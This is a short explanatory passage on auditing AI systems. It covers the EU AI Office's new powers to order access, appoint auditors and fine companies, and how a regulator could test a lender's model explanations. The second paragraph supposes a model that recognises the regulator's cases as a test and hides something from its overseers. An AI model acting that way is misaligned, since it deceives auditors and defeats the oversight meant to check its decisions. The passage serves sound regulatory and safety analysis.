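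The amendment published by the Council of the EU gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, some of the powers that independent checking requires. For the systems it supervises directly, the Office can order companies to provide access and explanations. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and fine companies for incorrect or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these systems include those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

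Checking the lender's explanations would be fairly simple. A regulator could choose the applications, include plenty from self-employed people, run the model on them, and compare its decisions with the explanations the lender would have sent. This comparison would be much weaker evidence about a model that might recognise the regulator's cases as a test. The regulator would then also need access to the model's internal activity and an estimate of how often its own methods miss a model that is hiding something.
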